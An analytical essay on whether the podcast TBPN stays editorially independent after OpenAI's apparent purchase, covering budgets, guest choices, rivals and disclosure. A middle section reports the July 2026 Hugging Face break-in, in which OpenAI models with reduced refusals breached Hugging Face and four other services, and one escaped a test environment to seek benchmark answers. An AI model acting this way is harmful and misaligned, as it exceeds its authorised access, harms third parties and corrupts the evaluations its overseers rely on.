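The advertising didn't stop at once. On 27 April AdExchanger (2026) still described AdQuick, an outdoor advertising company, as a sponsor of the show. TBPN was arranging a barter deal with AdQuick for about $800,000 of advertising space in Los Angeles, to use in an awards campaign. That is about a sixth of what the show earned in 2025. AdExchanger presumed AdQuick would get plenty of friendly mentions in return.

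OpenAI could easily replace the money advertisers would have paid. But when a show earns money, its makers can use that to justify its budget. TBPN's makers will have to argue that the show benefits OpenAI, and the easiest way to do that is to be useful to the people who decide its budget.

### How influence could work without an order

The budget is the most obvious way Lehane could influence the show. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI has used it to reward or punish TBPN, but it could matter even if Lehane isn't annoyed with the hosts. If the money comes out of his organization's budget, a request for another TBPN producer competes with a request for another lobbyist, and the hosts will want him to think well of them when he chooses.

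The influence of pay and shares is harder to judge while the hosts' terms stay private. According to Constantin, Brockman has said that OpenAI should be ready to go public in 2027. If the hosts own shares, good news about the company makes them richer. But one harsh segment seen by 70,000 viewers would hardly change the value of a company that size, so they would lose little by airing it. Any shares they earn only by staying would put more pressure on them.

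Career prospects probably influence the rest of the staff more than the hosts. Coogan and Hays could start another show, unless they agreed not to compete when they sold this one, as sellers often do. A young producer who hopes to move into OpenAI's marketing department has more reason to avoid being known as the person who booked an awkward guest. This is only a possibility, and the one hint that anyone at TBPN sees a future beyond the show is Hays's remark about moving from commentary to "real impact".

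Inside knowledge will almost certainly cause trouble at some point, because the team can't work on a product's marketing without knowing about the product. The planned share sale adds to the problem, because companies preparing to go public usually restrict what their employees say about the business, for sound legal reasons. If OpenAI's lawyers asked the hosts not to discuss its finances, the hosts would be wise to agree, and viewers would hear less about the subject just when investors most wanted to know about it. Neither side has said whether the lawyers have asked.

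The evidence for friendship is the strongest, since Coogan has described his long acquaintance with Altman on air. Under OpenAI's ownership, the hosts also work with some of the people whose products they discuss, and it is harder to make fun of a launch when you know the people who worked hard on it.

All of these could lead to self-censorship, though there is no direct evidence of it at TBPN. The nearest precedent inside OpenAI is its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, said in a parting message that it was becoming an advocacy arm for the company, according to a WIRED report that Lapowsky cites. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. The comparison is loose, because research goes through more hands before publication than a live remark does, but Cunningham's team was also supposed to tell the public things that OpenAI might not like.

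### The case against a political boss, and the replies

Critics of the reporting line can point out that Lehane is paid to help some laws pass and others fail, and that TBPN discusses AI regulation. Suppose a producer had wanted to invite Alex Bores on to the show in the spring of 2026 to explain the RAISE Act. Leading the Future was attacking Bores's candidacy, and the producer would have been working for Lehane, who reportedly advised it. Even if Lehane had no objection, most producers would have thought about the invitation for longer than they would have before the sale.

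Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* goes further and calls it "hardly surprising", given the purchase, that TBPN's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulators. Including Anthropic weakens the point, because Anthropic doesn't own TBPN. If the hosts agree with its leaders too, their general sympathy for the industry explains at least part of the pattern.

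Any other manager at OpenAI would also have an interest in the coverage. The head of a product team would care about reviews of that product, which are a regular part of a technology show. Lehane has less reason to care whether the hosts like a new version of ChatGPT, especially once Hazelbaker takes over responsibility for the company's reputation. His position makes slanted coverage most likely on AI law, data centres and elections, and less likely in reviews of coding tools. Kwon, who is probably Lehane's manager, has also tolerated dissent on policy. When some employees wanted to sign an open letter supporting SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, he sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wished.

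The end of advertising gives the show's defenders a better argument. The hosts no longer need to please two dozen companies, many in the industry they cover, and their owner can afford to let the show grow. Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing into*, thinks reliance on advertising and branded content would make editorial independence hard to sustain for a show of TBPN's size. Dropping the sponsors should therefore make coverage of most companies freer. It doesn't make coverage of OpenAI any freer, and it removes Google's money, which was a modest counterweight.

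Like Lehane, Hunt thinks an owner gains by keeping the audience's trust. He is an executive at HubSpot, a business software company that bought the newsletter The Hustle and the podcast *My First Million*, and he says HubSpot's outlets keep their editorial independence while bringing in customers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the example is real. It is also an easier case than TBPN, because a business newsletter can go months without needing to mention HubSpot, while TBPN can hardly go a week without discussing OpenAI.

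The argument from trust also depends on OpenAI losing what it paid for if viewers left. OpenAI would lose the audience but still employ the people whose marketing ideas had impressed Simo.

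## How the show has covered OpenAI since the sale

The pressures on TBPN's staff matter to viewers only if they change what airs. The show posts its full episodes online, so anyone can check how the hosts have handled bad news about OpenAI since April 2026. There has been a lot, including a long investigation of Sam Altman, a lawsuit from Elon Musk and a break-in at another company by OpenAI's models.

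### A show with little room to get softer

Martin Peers of The Information objected that such a friendly show had no use for a promise of independence. Memorandum's *OpenAI's Media Grab & The Illusion Of Independence* (2026), a newsletter article that takes up the argument, describes hosts who treat executives' job moves like sports trades. According to The Information, some other reporters made a similar jab after the sale, suggesting that two such enthusiasts were seldom critical enough to need editorial independence. Slate's writer was harsher, complaining of a trend in which "sycophancy and cozy relationships with the industry" are the best route to stardom and riches, in a line that Memorandum quotes.

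Slate's complaint makes it harder to compare the show's coverage before and after the sale. If friendliness can earn a show's founders more than $100 million, the hope of a sale may soften coverage in advance. Coogan and Hays must also have talked to OpenAI before they signed, and they had a reason to be pleasant about the company while negotiating a price. A fair baseline would therefore come from 2025, not the weeks just before the announcement, and would look at coverage of OpenAI in particular. Most descriptions of the old TBPN concern its manner with the whole industry, so they don't show whether the hosts were kinder to Altman, who had funded Coogan's first company, than to everyone else.

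Peers was probably right that the show's tone could hardly get softer, but its choice of stories could still change. Even if a host only reads out a newspaper's account of OpenAI's losses and makes a couple of jokes, tens of thousands of people hear about the losses. If he stops picking such stories, viewers will know less, even though the show will sound just as friendly.

### OpenAI's losses, on the first Monday

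On the day of the sale, the hosts opened with the news and spent about 21 minutes on it, according to the chapter times for the episode *OpenAI Acquires TBPN*. The following Monday, 6 April, they turned to a more awkward story about financial documents that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had shown to investors, which The Wall Street Journal had obtained. According to TBPN's transcript, Coogan read out that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 and burn through $85 billion that year, even after nearly doubling its sales.

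Coogan then read from a report in The Information, which said that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had voiced concerns about Altman's plans for spending and for selling shares to the public, and that Altman had left her out of some conversations about the company's finances. He told viewers where to find the rest. Within four days of the sale, the hosts had covered two stories that OpenAI would presumably have preferred them to skip.

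The hosts' own comments were milder than the articles. Hays said that OpenAI could adjust its spending on training and that finance chiefs had clashed with ambitious chief executives before. Coogan remembered similar tension at his first company and thought the usual rules might not apply to an entirely new technology. But he added that a company can't spend without limit on its models, because at some point it would be paying a trillion dollars for one more IQ point. The most critical remark came from a colleague called Tyler, who said that Anthropic's chief executive was being far more careful with money and called the Journal's chart "pretty crazy". Nobody asked whether Friar might be right or reminded viewers that OpenAI owned the show. The discussion lasted less than six minutes and had no guest.

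Earlier in the same episode, the hosts had spent about 24 minutes on a telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs. The New York Times had just presented it as a billion-dollar business built by one person. Coogan and Hays discussed its thin margins, a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, a class action and advertisements from doctors who apparently didn't exist. They had booked the founder, who dropped out. They also brought on a neurosurgeon, Jonathan Slotkin, who called for closer scrutiny of the company's medical claims.

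So the hosts can scrutinize a company closely when they want to, which counts against Peers. They spent about a quarter as much time on OpenAI's finances and showed very little of the same suspicion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though. Coogan had a lot to say because he had co-founded a nicotine business, where people dreaded warning letters from the same regulator. Inventing doctors is also more serious than making large losses and disclosing them to investors.

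The same broadcast contains a better sign of independence, because the hosts did little to promote a paper that OpenAI had published that day. The paper was about redistribution and the social safety net in an age of very capable AI, the sort of document that Chris Lehane's side of the company would want people to discuss. Coogan admitted that he hadn't read it. Hays repeated somebody's reply to it, "just put the tokens in the bag, bro", and both promised to get to it later in the week. Coogan half-remembered that it proposed a four-day working week, and Hays joked that he wanted all his enemies to adopt one immediately.

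### The New Yorker article and Musk's lawsuit

In the same week, the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and asked in the title whether he could be trusted. On 14 April, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The episode, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, covered questions the article had raised about possible fraud, OpenAI's safety record and Altman's entanglements in the Gulf. Two days later, Farrow spoke for an hour on another podcast, in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's "unconstrained" relationship with the truth* (2026).

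TBPN's chapter list for 6 April has no item on the article, but that is weak evidence that the hosts ignored it. The article may not have been out when they went on air, and they could have covered it later that week. They also discuss a lot of news in a block called "Timeline Reactions", and the chapter list doesn't name the subjects covered there.

The best evidence in the recordings would be an interview with Farrow or Marantz. Both were clearly willing to talk, so half an hour with either would strongly suggest that TBPN felt free to choose its guests. Reading out a few posts about the article would be weaker evidence, because the hosts could pick posts that joked about it and skip the allegations.

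Jury selection in Musk's lawsuit began on 27 April, according to Memorandum. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others of misleading him about keeping OpenAI a non-profit when he gave it about $38 million. He at first sought up to $134 billion, then asked the court to remove Altman as chief executive and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. His evidence included a page from Brockman's 2017 diary, in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI professed its commitment to the non-profit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie".

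None of the episode titles that Coogan and Hays published between 26 May and 3 June mentions the trial. They mention Ferrari's first electric car, an exploding rocket and the success of YouTubers at the box office. These episodes came out a month after jury selection, so their titles don't show how the hosts covered the diary or the opening of the trial.

The trial is also a poor test of editorial independence because the hosts' employer was a defendant, and companies' lawyers usually tell staff not to discuss a case in public. If TBPN said little about it, legal caution would explain that as well as loyalty would. A newspaper that is sued can at least have a reporter cover the case independently of its lawyers, whereas the people who would discuss the case on TBPN also do marketing for OpenAI.

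### The break-in at Hugging Face

TBPN's coverage of the July break-in is easier to trace. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. A few days later OpenAI wrote that its models were responsible and that, for an evaluation, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

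The hosts had covered the story by 23 July at the latest, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure and days after OpenAI's. That day's half-hour digest, TBPN's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science's Golden Age* (2026), opened with it. The title attributes the hack to "AI agents" and doesn't mention OpenAI. A machine-written summary of the digest names the company and describes one of its models escaping a test environment to look for answers to a benchmark. The hosts probably named OpenAI too, but the summary alone can't confirm what they said.

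Coogan and Hays returned to the story on 6 August, after OpenAI had released more details. It is the first item in the chapter list they published with the episode, at about eight and a half minutes and with no guest. This time both the chapter title and the digest title name OpenAI. The placement and titles suggest that no one was trying to bury the story.

Business reporters were asking harder questions by then. The next day, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that its agents had breached four other services. It was unclear whether the law would treat the agents as part of the company, and Fortune expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it went public. A show about technology and business would naturally cover these questions, but they are also the ones a company preparing to sell shares would most want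 its employees not to discuss.

The table shows how long the hosts spent on the late-summer chapters that were most clearly about OpenAI, going by the published start times.

| Date (2026) | Chapter | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Astra Ends Math | 5 minutes |
| 4 August | Apple Escalates OpenAI Lawsuit | 4 minutes |
| 6 August | OpenAI Details Hugging Face Incident | 9 minutes |
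| 7 August | OpenAI's Device Takes Shape | 8 minutes |
| 31 August | OpenAI's Jalapeño Chip | 8 minutes |
| 4 September | Astra Reactions | 21 minutes |
| 8 September | Astra Reactions | 12 minutes |
| 11 September | Interview with an OpenAI intern about robotics | 14 minutes |

The show spent about 13 minutes of these chapters on OpenAI's troubles and nearly 70 on its products, research and staff. The news explains a lot of that gap, though it looks bad for the hosts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, at the start of September, and any technology show would have spent a long time on that. The list also begins on 28 July, so it misses the first and busiest days of the Hugging Face story. The hosts may have criticised Astra during some of those 33 minutes of reactions.

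### No unsold TBPN for comparison

The best way to measure the sale's effect would be to compare TBPN with a version of the show that had the same hosts and covered the same news, but that OpenAI had never bought. The obvious substitute is the show's own past, but that comparison can mislead if the news has changed. Suppose a quarter of TBPN's segments on OpenAI were critical in both 2025 and 2026, while the share of OpenAI news that was bad rose from a quarter to half. Hosts who followed the news as they had before would have been critical in half of their 2026 segments, so the unchanged share would mean that the show had become much softer on OpenAI.

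Comparing the show's coverage of OpenAI with its coverage of OpenAI's rivals over the same months would help, though the comparison would be imperfect because the rivals had different news.

The 6 April episode rules out a blanket ban on unwelcome stories about OpenAI, at least in the first week, and the 6 August episode rules out a ban on the Hugging Face story. But recordings cannot show which guests producers decided not to invite.

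There is still no public evidence that OpenAI has blocked a segment or punished anyone for one. Coogan said the hosts could say whatever they wanted, but he said it on the day of the sale, when OpenAI had barely had a chance to interfere. A new statement from him after the Hugging Face segments would be stronger evidence of independence, and a statement from a producer who had left the company would be stronger still.

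### Columbia Journalism Review's verdict

In a December 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article on technology podcasts, Kyle Paoletta linked the purchase to the hosts' agreement with AI companies' leaders about regulation. The article is the most prominent judgement of the show since the sale. Paoletta also quoted Hays on the Hugging Face break-in: "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem."

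The quotation is weak evidence for the claim about regulation. Hays was talking about products that companies might sell, and someone could agree with him and still want strict laws. Paoletta uses it to make a narrower point, that people in this part of the media treated the attack as good for business. The quotation supports that point well enough, though it is a single sentence from a show that discussed the break-in on at least two days.

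It does show what caught Hays's attention. Lawmakers from both parties were calling for investigations and legal action, and in a September poll that Paoletta cites, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Hays thought first of the market for security software. He wasn't quite defending OpenAI, but he moved the conversation away from what it did wrong, which was very convenient for the company.

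TBPN's guest list supports the narrower point better than the quotation does. On 1 September the show broadcast from a conference run by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described how AI speeds up attacks and presented new products for stopping them. The next day Nikesh Arora, the head of another security company, Palo Alto Networks, argued for fighting AI attacks with AI defences. A week later Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, favoured practical security products over what he saw as speculative debates about AI safety. Kurtz and Arora sell security software and Tan backs start-ups, so all three could gain from the fear that Hays mentioned.

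In the late-summer listings, the titles are the best evidence for the claim about regulation. On 2 September the hosts titled a digest "Another AI Safety Kerfuffle". On 11 September they opened with 21 minutes on Washington and the risks of AI, and used the digest's title to ask what "AI Doomers" were proposing. Both titles lean the way Paoletta describes, but the length of the 11 September segment shows that the hosts weren't avoiding the subject.

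OpenAI's ownership is a weaker explanation for all this than Paoletta suggests, partly because his own examples include similar reactions on podcasts that OpenAI doesn't own. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel was more interested in the technical details of the break-in than in the law, and compared the agents' teamwork to the army that Philip II of Macedon built. The venture capitalists who host *All-In* went much further than TBPN, discussing whether a researcher's public warning about AI was part of a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation. If these podcasters also brush such worries aside, TBPN's hosts might well have done the same without the sale.

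Paoletta is therefore probably right about the hosts' sympathies, but he hasn't shown that OpenAI caused them. To show that, he would need to find an issue on which Coogan and Hays once disagreed with OpenAI but now agree with it, or one on which they side with OpenAI and similar podcasters don't.

### Greg Brockman's interview and the autumn stories

Greg Brockman came on the show on 8 September. TBPN also released the conversation as a separate episode, whose description lists a famous mathematical problem that OpenAI had solved, the new model, AI agents, healthcare, image generation and lessons from an earlier product. The description doesn't mention the Hugging Face break-in, the diary or Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped fund.

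Descriptions are written to attract listeners, so they may leave out awkward questions. But the interview was a rare chance to ask Brockman some. He had been at the centre of the trial and was helping to pay for a political campaign on AI law, and his company's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. A host who wanted to show that nothing had changed could have spent five minutes on any of these topics and still had plenty of time for mathematics. But Brockman is one of the most senior people at the company that employs the hosts, and few people would enjoy cross-examining such a senior colleague on camera.

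Three harder tests of TBPN's independence came in the autumn, after the period the late-summer listings cover. The dispute over the super PAC involved Lehane himself, who reportedly advises the group. OpenAI also dismissed safety researchers, and in November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. The recordings from those months will show how TBPN covered each story.

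The dismissals are the clearest test of how freely TBPN chooses its guests, because two of the researchers were willing to be interviewed. In October the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose invited them on to the second episode of a new podcast to give their side and say what worried them, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). An invitation from TBPN would be better evidence of independence than jokes about OpenAI's product names. If they never appeared on TBPN, the reason would be harder to judge, because they might have declined to go on a show that their former employer owns, or OpenAI's lawyers might have warned the hosts to stay out of a dispute with former staff.

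The Axios report should have been easier to cover because it was about both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the hosts could treat it as an industry story without singling out their owner. It would be worrying if they skipped even this report. A lively discussion would be mildly reassuring, particularly if they spent as long on the fears inside OpenAI as on those inside Anthropic.

### Naming the sponsors but not the owner

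On 6 April, when TBPN had apparently just dropped its advertisements, people in the live chat demanded an ad break, and Coogan promised to find some way to bring the idea back. OpenAI had reportedly planned to close the show's advertising business, but that plan seems to have changed. The descriptions of episodes from late May name no sponsors, but those from 1 June onwards list ten companies as making the show possible, including Ramp, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Figma.

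OpenAI is no longer the only known source of money for TBPN, though the descriptions don't show how much the sponsors pay or who keeps the money. That makes the show a little less dependent on its owner. The sponsors are also another possible explanation for Hays's remark about fear and commercial solutions. Two of them, Cisco and CrowdStrike, sell security products, and the remark suits them at least as well as it suits OpenAI.

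The show has been less consistent about disclosing its ties to OpenAI. Anyone who watched the first 21 minutes on 2 April would have learned that OpenAI was buying the show. Four days later, the hosts discussed OpenAI's losses, its finance chief and its policy paper without mentioning that they worked there. They came closest at the very end, when Hays read out a joke about all the LinkedIn posts on "the TBPN acquisition", which didn't name the buyer. They may have assumed that everyone watching knew, and four days after the sale most viewers probably did.

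In early June, the standard description under each episode named the hosts, the ten sponsors and four famous guests, including Sam Altman, but did not say that he ran the company that owned the programme. The hosts may well mention OpenAI's ownership on air on other days, but a newcomer relying on the description would learn that Ramp supports TBPN and not that OpenAI owns it. Adding "owned by OpenAI" to the description would fix that.

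## How the show has treated OpenAI's competitors since the sale

On the day OpenAI bought TBPN, Axios asked whether the show would still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors, and SiliconANGLE thought their executives might be harder to persuade to appear. Even if the hosts choose to talk about Anthropic or Google fairly, people from those companies can decline to come on. Axios suggested that TBPN might end up talking mostly to OpenAI's current or potential partners and investors.

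### Why a rival might refuse or accept

John Coogan has since given rivals a good reason to refuse to appear on TBPN. In July 2026, he told Eric Newcomer, a journalist who covers venture capital, that he and Jordi Hays have time to help OpenAI with marketing after the show ends at 2 p.m. (Newcomer Pod, *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI*, 2026). Much of that work now concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and sales to large companies. Coogan said the hosts talk to the chief executives of such companies all day and want to help OpenAI "win in that arena".

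Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers. If one of its product managers went on TBPN to explain why banks prefer its model, Claude, the two hosts might spend that afternoon working on a campaign for OpenAI's Codex. The show also runs advertisements for Codex, so the interview could run next to one. Guests usually share clips of their interviews, which brings in more viewers, so a guest from a rival company would be helping to build the audience of a show OpenAI owns.

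A competitor's main reason to accept an invitation to TBPN is the audience. Coogan thinks guests come on the show to reach people they wouldn't reach on CNBC or Bloomberg, and he tells founders to go on all three. Many of the founders and executives who watch presumably help choose which AI models their companies pay for, and a rival that stays away makes it easier for OpenAI to win their business. The interviews are also easy, with the hosts friendly to guests in what Coogan calls "golden retriever mode". If they dropped that manner only for OpenAI's competitors, a guest could complain in public and embarrass OpenAI.

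None of the five rivals considered here (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI) appears to have said publicly whether its staff may go on the show.

### Altman and Anthropic on the same show

Before the sale, competitors sometimes appeared within minutes of each other. In October 2025 Jacob Andreou, who led product and growth at Microsoft AI, discussed Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, for about 18 minutes. Later in the same show Adam Fry of OpenAI discussed its new web browser for about 12 minutes, according to Coogan and Hays's published chapter times. Microsoft is both a rival of OpenAI and a large investor in it, and Andreou talked about using OpenAI's GPT-5 in Copilot.

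The show of 5 February 2026 is a better example, because OpenAI and Anthropic were quarrelling publicly. Anthropic had made Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in AI chatbots when OpenAI was about to put them in ChatGPT. Both companies also released new models that day. Sam Altman was on the show for about 37 minutes, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was then on for about 27.

The hosts released Altman's part separately as TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* and advertised his response to Anthropic's "attack ads" in the title. The description lists the ads first, then OpenAI's new coding model, managing AI agents, and shortages of chips and power. The summary of Douglas's interview covers Anthropic's new model and how well it codes, but doesn't mention the ads. Douglas may have discussed them anyway, but the hosts promoted only Altman's side of the argument.

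Coogan told Newcomer that he and Hays had been "over the moon" about advertisements in ChatGPT when almost nobody else was, and that this made their interviews with OpenAI friendlier. TBPN depended on advertising at the time and had bought a Super Bowl commercial. The hosts therefore already agreed with OpenAI on the point Anthropic was attacking, two months before OpenAI bought the show. Still, they had an Anthropic employee on the same afternoon, who was willing to appear after Altman.

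### Counting the guests

The table covers only 22 shows, seven from before the sale and 15 from after it. It counts the guests whom Coogan and Hays named in their episode titles and notes. It omits their spring and early summer shows and everything after 11 September. A proper count would compare several months of shows on each side of the sale.

| Shows (2026) | Number of shows | Guests from OpenAI | Guests from the five rivals |
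|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 9 February | 3 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic |
| 3–6 March | 4 | None | None |
| 7–14 August | 6 | None | None |
| 31 August–11 September | 9 | Greg Brockman, president; Thijs Simonian, intern | None |

Altman is the only chief executive in the table. "None" means that no guest was identifiable as a current employee, so it doesn't count former employees. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and appeared on the show in August to talk about his next company.

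The fairest comparison is between 3–6 March and 8–11 September, because each was a run of four shows from Tuesday to Friday. OpenAI had no guests in the first week and two in the second, while its rivals had none in either. But using the February shows instead of the March ones makes it look as if Anthropic stopped appearing after the sale, so the comparison depends too much on one booking to show a trend.

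The table does not include two other guests. Connor Hayes appeared on 16 June, according to Coogan and Hays. He is probably the Meta executive who runs Threads, a social network that competes with X, and if so, at least one rival's manager has appeared since the sale. Another OpenAI guest, a product manager for ChatGPT, appeared in early October.

The guest lists offer some support for Axios's guess about partners and investors. In July the hosts interviewed Lisa Su, the head of AMD, which supplies chips to OpenAI. In August they interviewed Samir Kaul of Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, and on 1 September a manager from Nvidia, which is both a supplier and an investor. But TBPN had similar guests before the sale. In October 2025 it interviewed another Nvidia manager and the chief executive of Crusoe, which was building a huge data centre in Texas for OpenAI to use. OpenAI has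 so many partners that a technology show would struggle to avoid them.

### Why a missing rival is hard to interpret

If nobody from Anthropic appears on the show for a month, the producers may not have asked, Anthropic may have declined, or it may have had nothing to announce. Only the first would be a failure of editorial independence, and only if the producers were influenced by OpenAI's interests. A refusal would be a drawback of OpenAI owning the show, which no promise from OpenAI could remove.

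Anthropic had another reason to keep quiet last summer. By 1 June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and by 20 November it had completed a record-breaking offering (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Machine Gods*). Its lawyers may have wanted its executives off every talk show until the offering was complete. But this can't fully explain who appears on TBPN, because OpenAI had also filed in June and its president still went on the show in September.

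Coogan told Newcomer that the hosts don't usually ask companies for comment before criticizing them, but often invite the people they discuss onto the show. As an example, he said they had invited the makers of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model. He didn't say whether anyone accepted, and he gave no example involving an American competitor. He also said that a team now handles bookings and that complaints rarely reach him, so he may not know how often rivals decline.

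Elon Musk's absence from TBPN predates its April 2026 sale to OpenAI, which he was suing, so it is weak evidence that he was boycotting the show because of its new owner. Coogan said Musk had never been on the show, although he thought Musk would make an interesting guest.

Looking at where else a rival's executives appeared would help explain their absence from TBPN. If Anthropic launched a model and sent an executive to CNBC, Bloomberg and several podcasts but not to TBPN, it would be fair to rule out a lack of news or a reluctance to give interviews, but it still wouldn't be clear whether TBPN had invited the company. A TBPN producer could answer that by publishing how many invitations the show sent to each company and how many were accepted, without revealing anything about the people invited.

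### Anthropic's safety policy and its dispute with the Pentagon

TBPN ran unflattering headlines about Anthropic before the sale. On 5 February the hosts spent about 16 minutes on a segment called "Anthropic's Trust Nuke". On 25 February they put "Anthropic's New Stance on Safety" in the title of the full show, and the next day they called a digest "Anthropic Abandons Safety", according to the podcast directory StationLM. The hosts were already rude about Anthropic in February, so OpenAI's money isn't needed to explain why they were rude about it in August, although talks about the sale may have begun by February.

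The hosts also gave Anthropic's defenders plenty of time. In early March Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and OpenAI had just made its own agreement with the Pentagon. *TBPN Live* lists three relevant items for 4 March: four minutes on Altman's defence of his deal, seven or eight on Anthropic's strategy, and a 29-minute interview with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball criticized the government for punishing Anthropic over a contract dispute and warned that this could damage foreign trust in American AI companies. Two days later the hosts spent six minutes on an apology by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a leaked memo.

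That is a lot of time to give a view that helped Anthropic in a story where the other company was OpenAI. The interview is a useful baseline for coverage of the same dispute after the sale. The hosts couldn't repeat it with Ball as an outside guest, though, because he is now their colleague. The title of a digest that Coogan and Hays published on 19 June announced that he had joined OpenAI.

The show's titles didn't become much ruder about competitors after the sale. A June digest had "Anthropic Drama" in its title, and so did one in mid-August, at least in the version that Coogan and Hays sent to one podcast directory. Another directory lists what seems to be the same August digest under a title that mentions Tesla's Roadster, car week and a drinks company, but not Anthropic. Someone apparently changed the title, but it isn't clear which version came first. If Anthropic was removed, the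 change slightly softened the OpenAI-owned show's treatment of a competitor, though the reason may equally have been that someone thought the Roadster would attract more clicks.

On 9 September the hosts spent about eight minutes on a researcher who had quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and they put the story in that day's digest title. It was reasonable to cover. A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed safety researchers, which was a similar story, although the Anthropic researcher had resigned. The two stories are one of the closest available matches between bad news for OpenAI and bad news for a rival. If the hosts gave the dismissals much less than eight minutes, or kept them out of the titles, that would be stronger evidence of favoritism toward OpenAI than their jokes about Anthropic.

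### Anthropic's share offering

The hosts spent little time on the first news of Anthropic's plan to go public. In the chapter times Coogan and Hays published for 1 June, "Anthropic IPO" lasts one minute, compared with 32 minutes for YouTubers' success at the box office and 13 for Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public stake in AI companies. The digest's title still mentioned Anthropic's filing. According to a summary of TBPN's *YouTubers Win at the Box Office, Bernie Wants Public Stake in AI* (2026), the hosts presented the filing as part of a race among AI companies to go public.

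One minute seems short for a business show. In March, before the sale, the same hosts spent about 11 minutes on a report that SpaceX might go public at a $1.75 trillion valuation. But Anthropic's filing was confidential, so the hosts had no accounts to discuss, whereas they could debate SpaceX's enormous valuation. They may also have returned to Anthropic later in the week.

Anthropic's share offering would be a much better test. By then Anthropic had published its accounts, and OpenAI, the hosts' employer, was preparing to ask many of the same investors for money, so its interests were mixed. A strong offering would suggest that investors wanted AI shares, which was good for OpenAI, but it would also set a standard that OpenAI might fail to meet. A viewer deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares would need to know about these interests and, ideally, hear from an analyst who worked for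 neither company.

### Meta, Microsoft, Google and xAI

The hosts discussed Meta more than any other rival in late summer. The table uses the start times Coogan and Hays published to show how long they spent between 7 August and 11 September on the chapters most clearly about the five rivals.

| Date (2026) | Chapter | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Meta Faces Major Child Safety Case | 9 minutes |
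| 10 August | Zuck's AI Future | 25 minutes |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 4 minutes |
| 14 August | Cami Clark's Anthropic Influence | 15 minutes |
| 31 August | Meta Addiction | 17 minutes |
| 9 September | Meta Launches Muse AI Agent | 16 minutes |
| 9 September | Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI | 8 minutes |

The hosts spent about 41 minutes on Meta's plans and products and 26 on its legal troubles. Trouble took up a larger share of the coverage of Meta than of OpenAI in the late-summer chapters, partly because Meta settled a set of lawsuits over addiction in late August.

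TBPN also covered Meta's troubles in court before the sale. The title of a digest from late March, about a week before the announcement, mentioned a trial that Meta and YouTube had lost. The lengths in the table don't measure tone, so the 25 minutes of "Zuck's AI Future" could be admiring or teasing.

The hosts also cover executives and researchers who move between companies. TBPN ran a digest title in March about OpenAI hiring Meta's top advertising executive, and one in June about OpenAI hiring Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher at Google. These stories make OpenAI look good, but the hosts were already covering such hires before the sale.

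The digest that Coogan and Hays released on 3 June opened with Microsoft's new AI projects and described the company as taking on the leading AI developers, a very favourable headline for a competitor. Google hardly appears in the late-summer chapter titles, apart from a digest on 6 August that mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory. The show gave xAI's new model, Grok 4.6, four minutes, far less than it gave GPT-6 Astra, though Astra was the bigger release.

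### Disclosure when the subject is a rival

Newcomer asked Coogan whether he mentions OpenAI's ownership each time OpenAI comes up. Coogan said no, though he has mentioned it on air. He thinks the sale got so much attention that everybody knows, and he pointed out that OpenAI appears on the show's on-screen ticker. Newcomer replied that the ticker promotes Codex and doesn't feel like a statement of ownership. The June episode descriptions have the same problem because they list Codex, with a link to OpenAI's website, among the companies that make the show possible, as if it were another sponsor like Shopify.

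Disclosure may matter more in a segment about Anthropic than in one about OpenAI. When Coogan spends eight minutes on a worried Anthropic researcher, nothing in the story reminds viewers that he works for a competitor.

For stories about OpenAI, Coogan prefers another remedy, bringing in someone independent. During Musk's lawsuit, he said, the hosts invited Mike Isaac of The New York Times to explain what was happening. This is sensible, and the hosts could do the same for stories about rivals. Isaac could discuss Anthropic's share offering as easily as OpenAI's trial, and a guest who knows Anthropic's business would probably notice if the hosts were being unfair to the company.

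### Depending on Elon Musk's X

TBPN also relies on X. Musk owns both X and xAI, an OpenAI rival, and he has sued OpenAI. The hosts still reacted to posts on X during part of most late-summer shows. They also stream the show there, where it has a much larger following than on YouTube.

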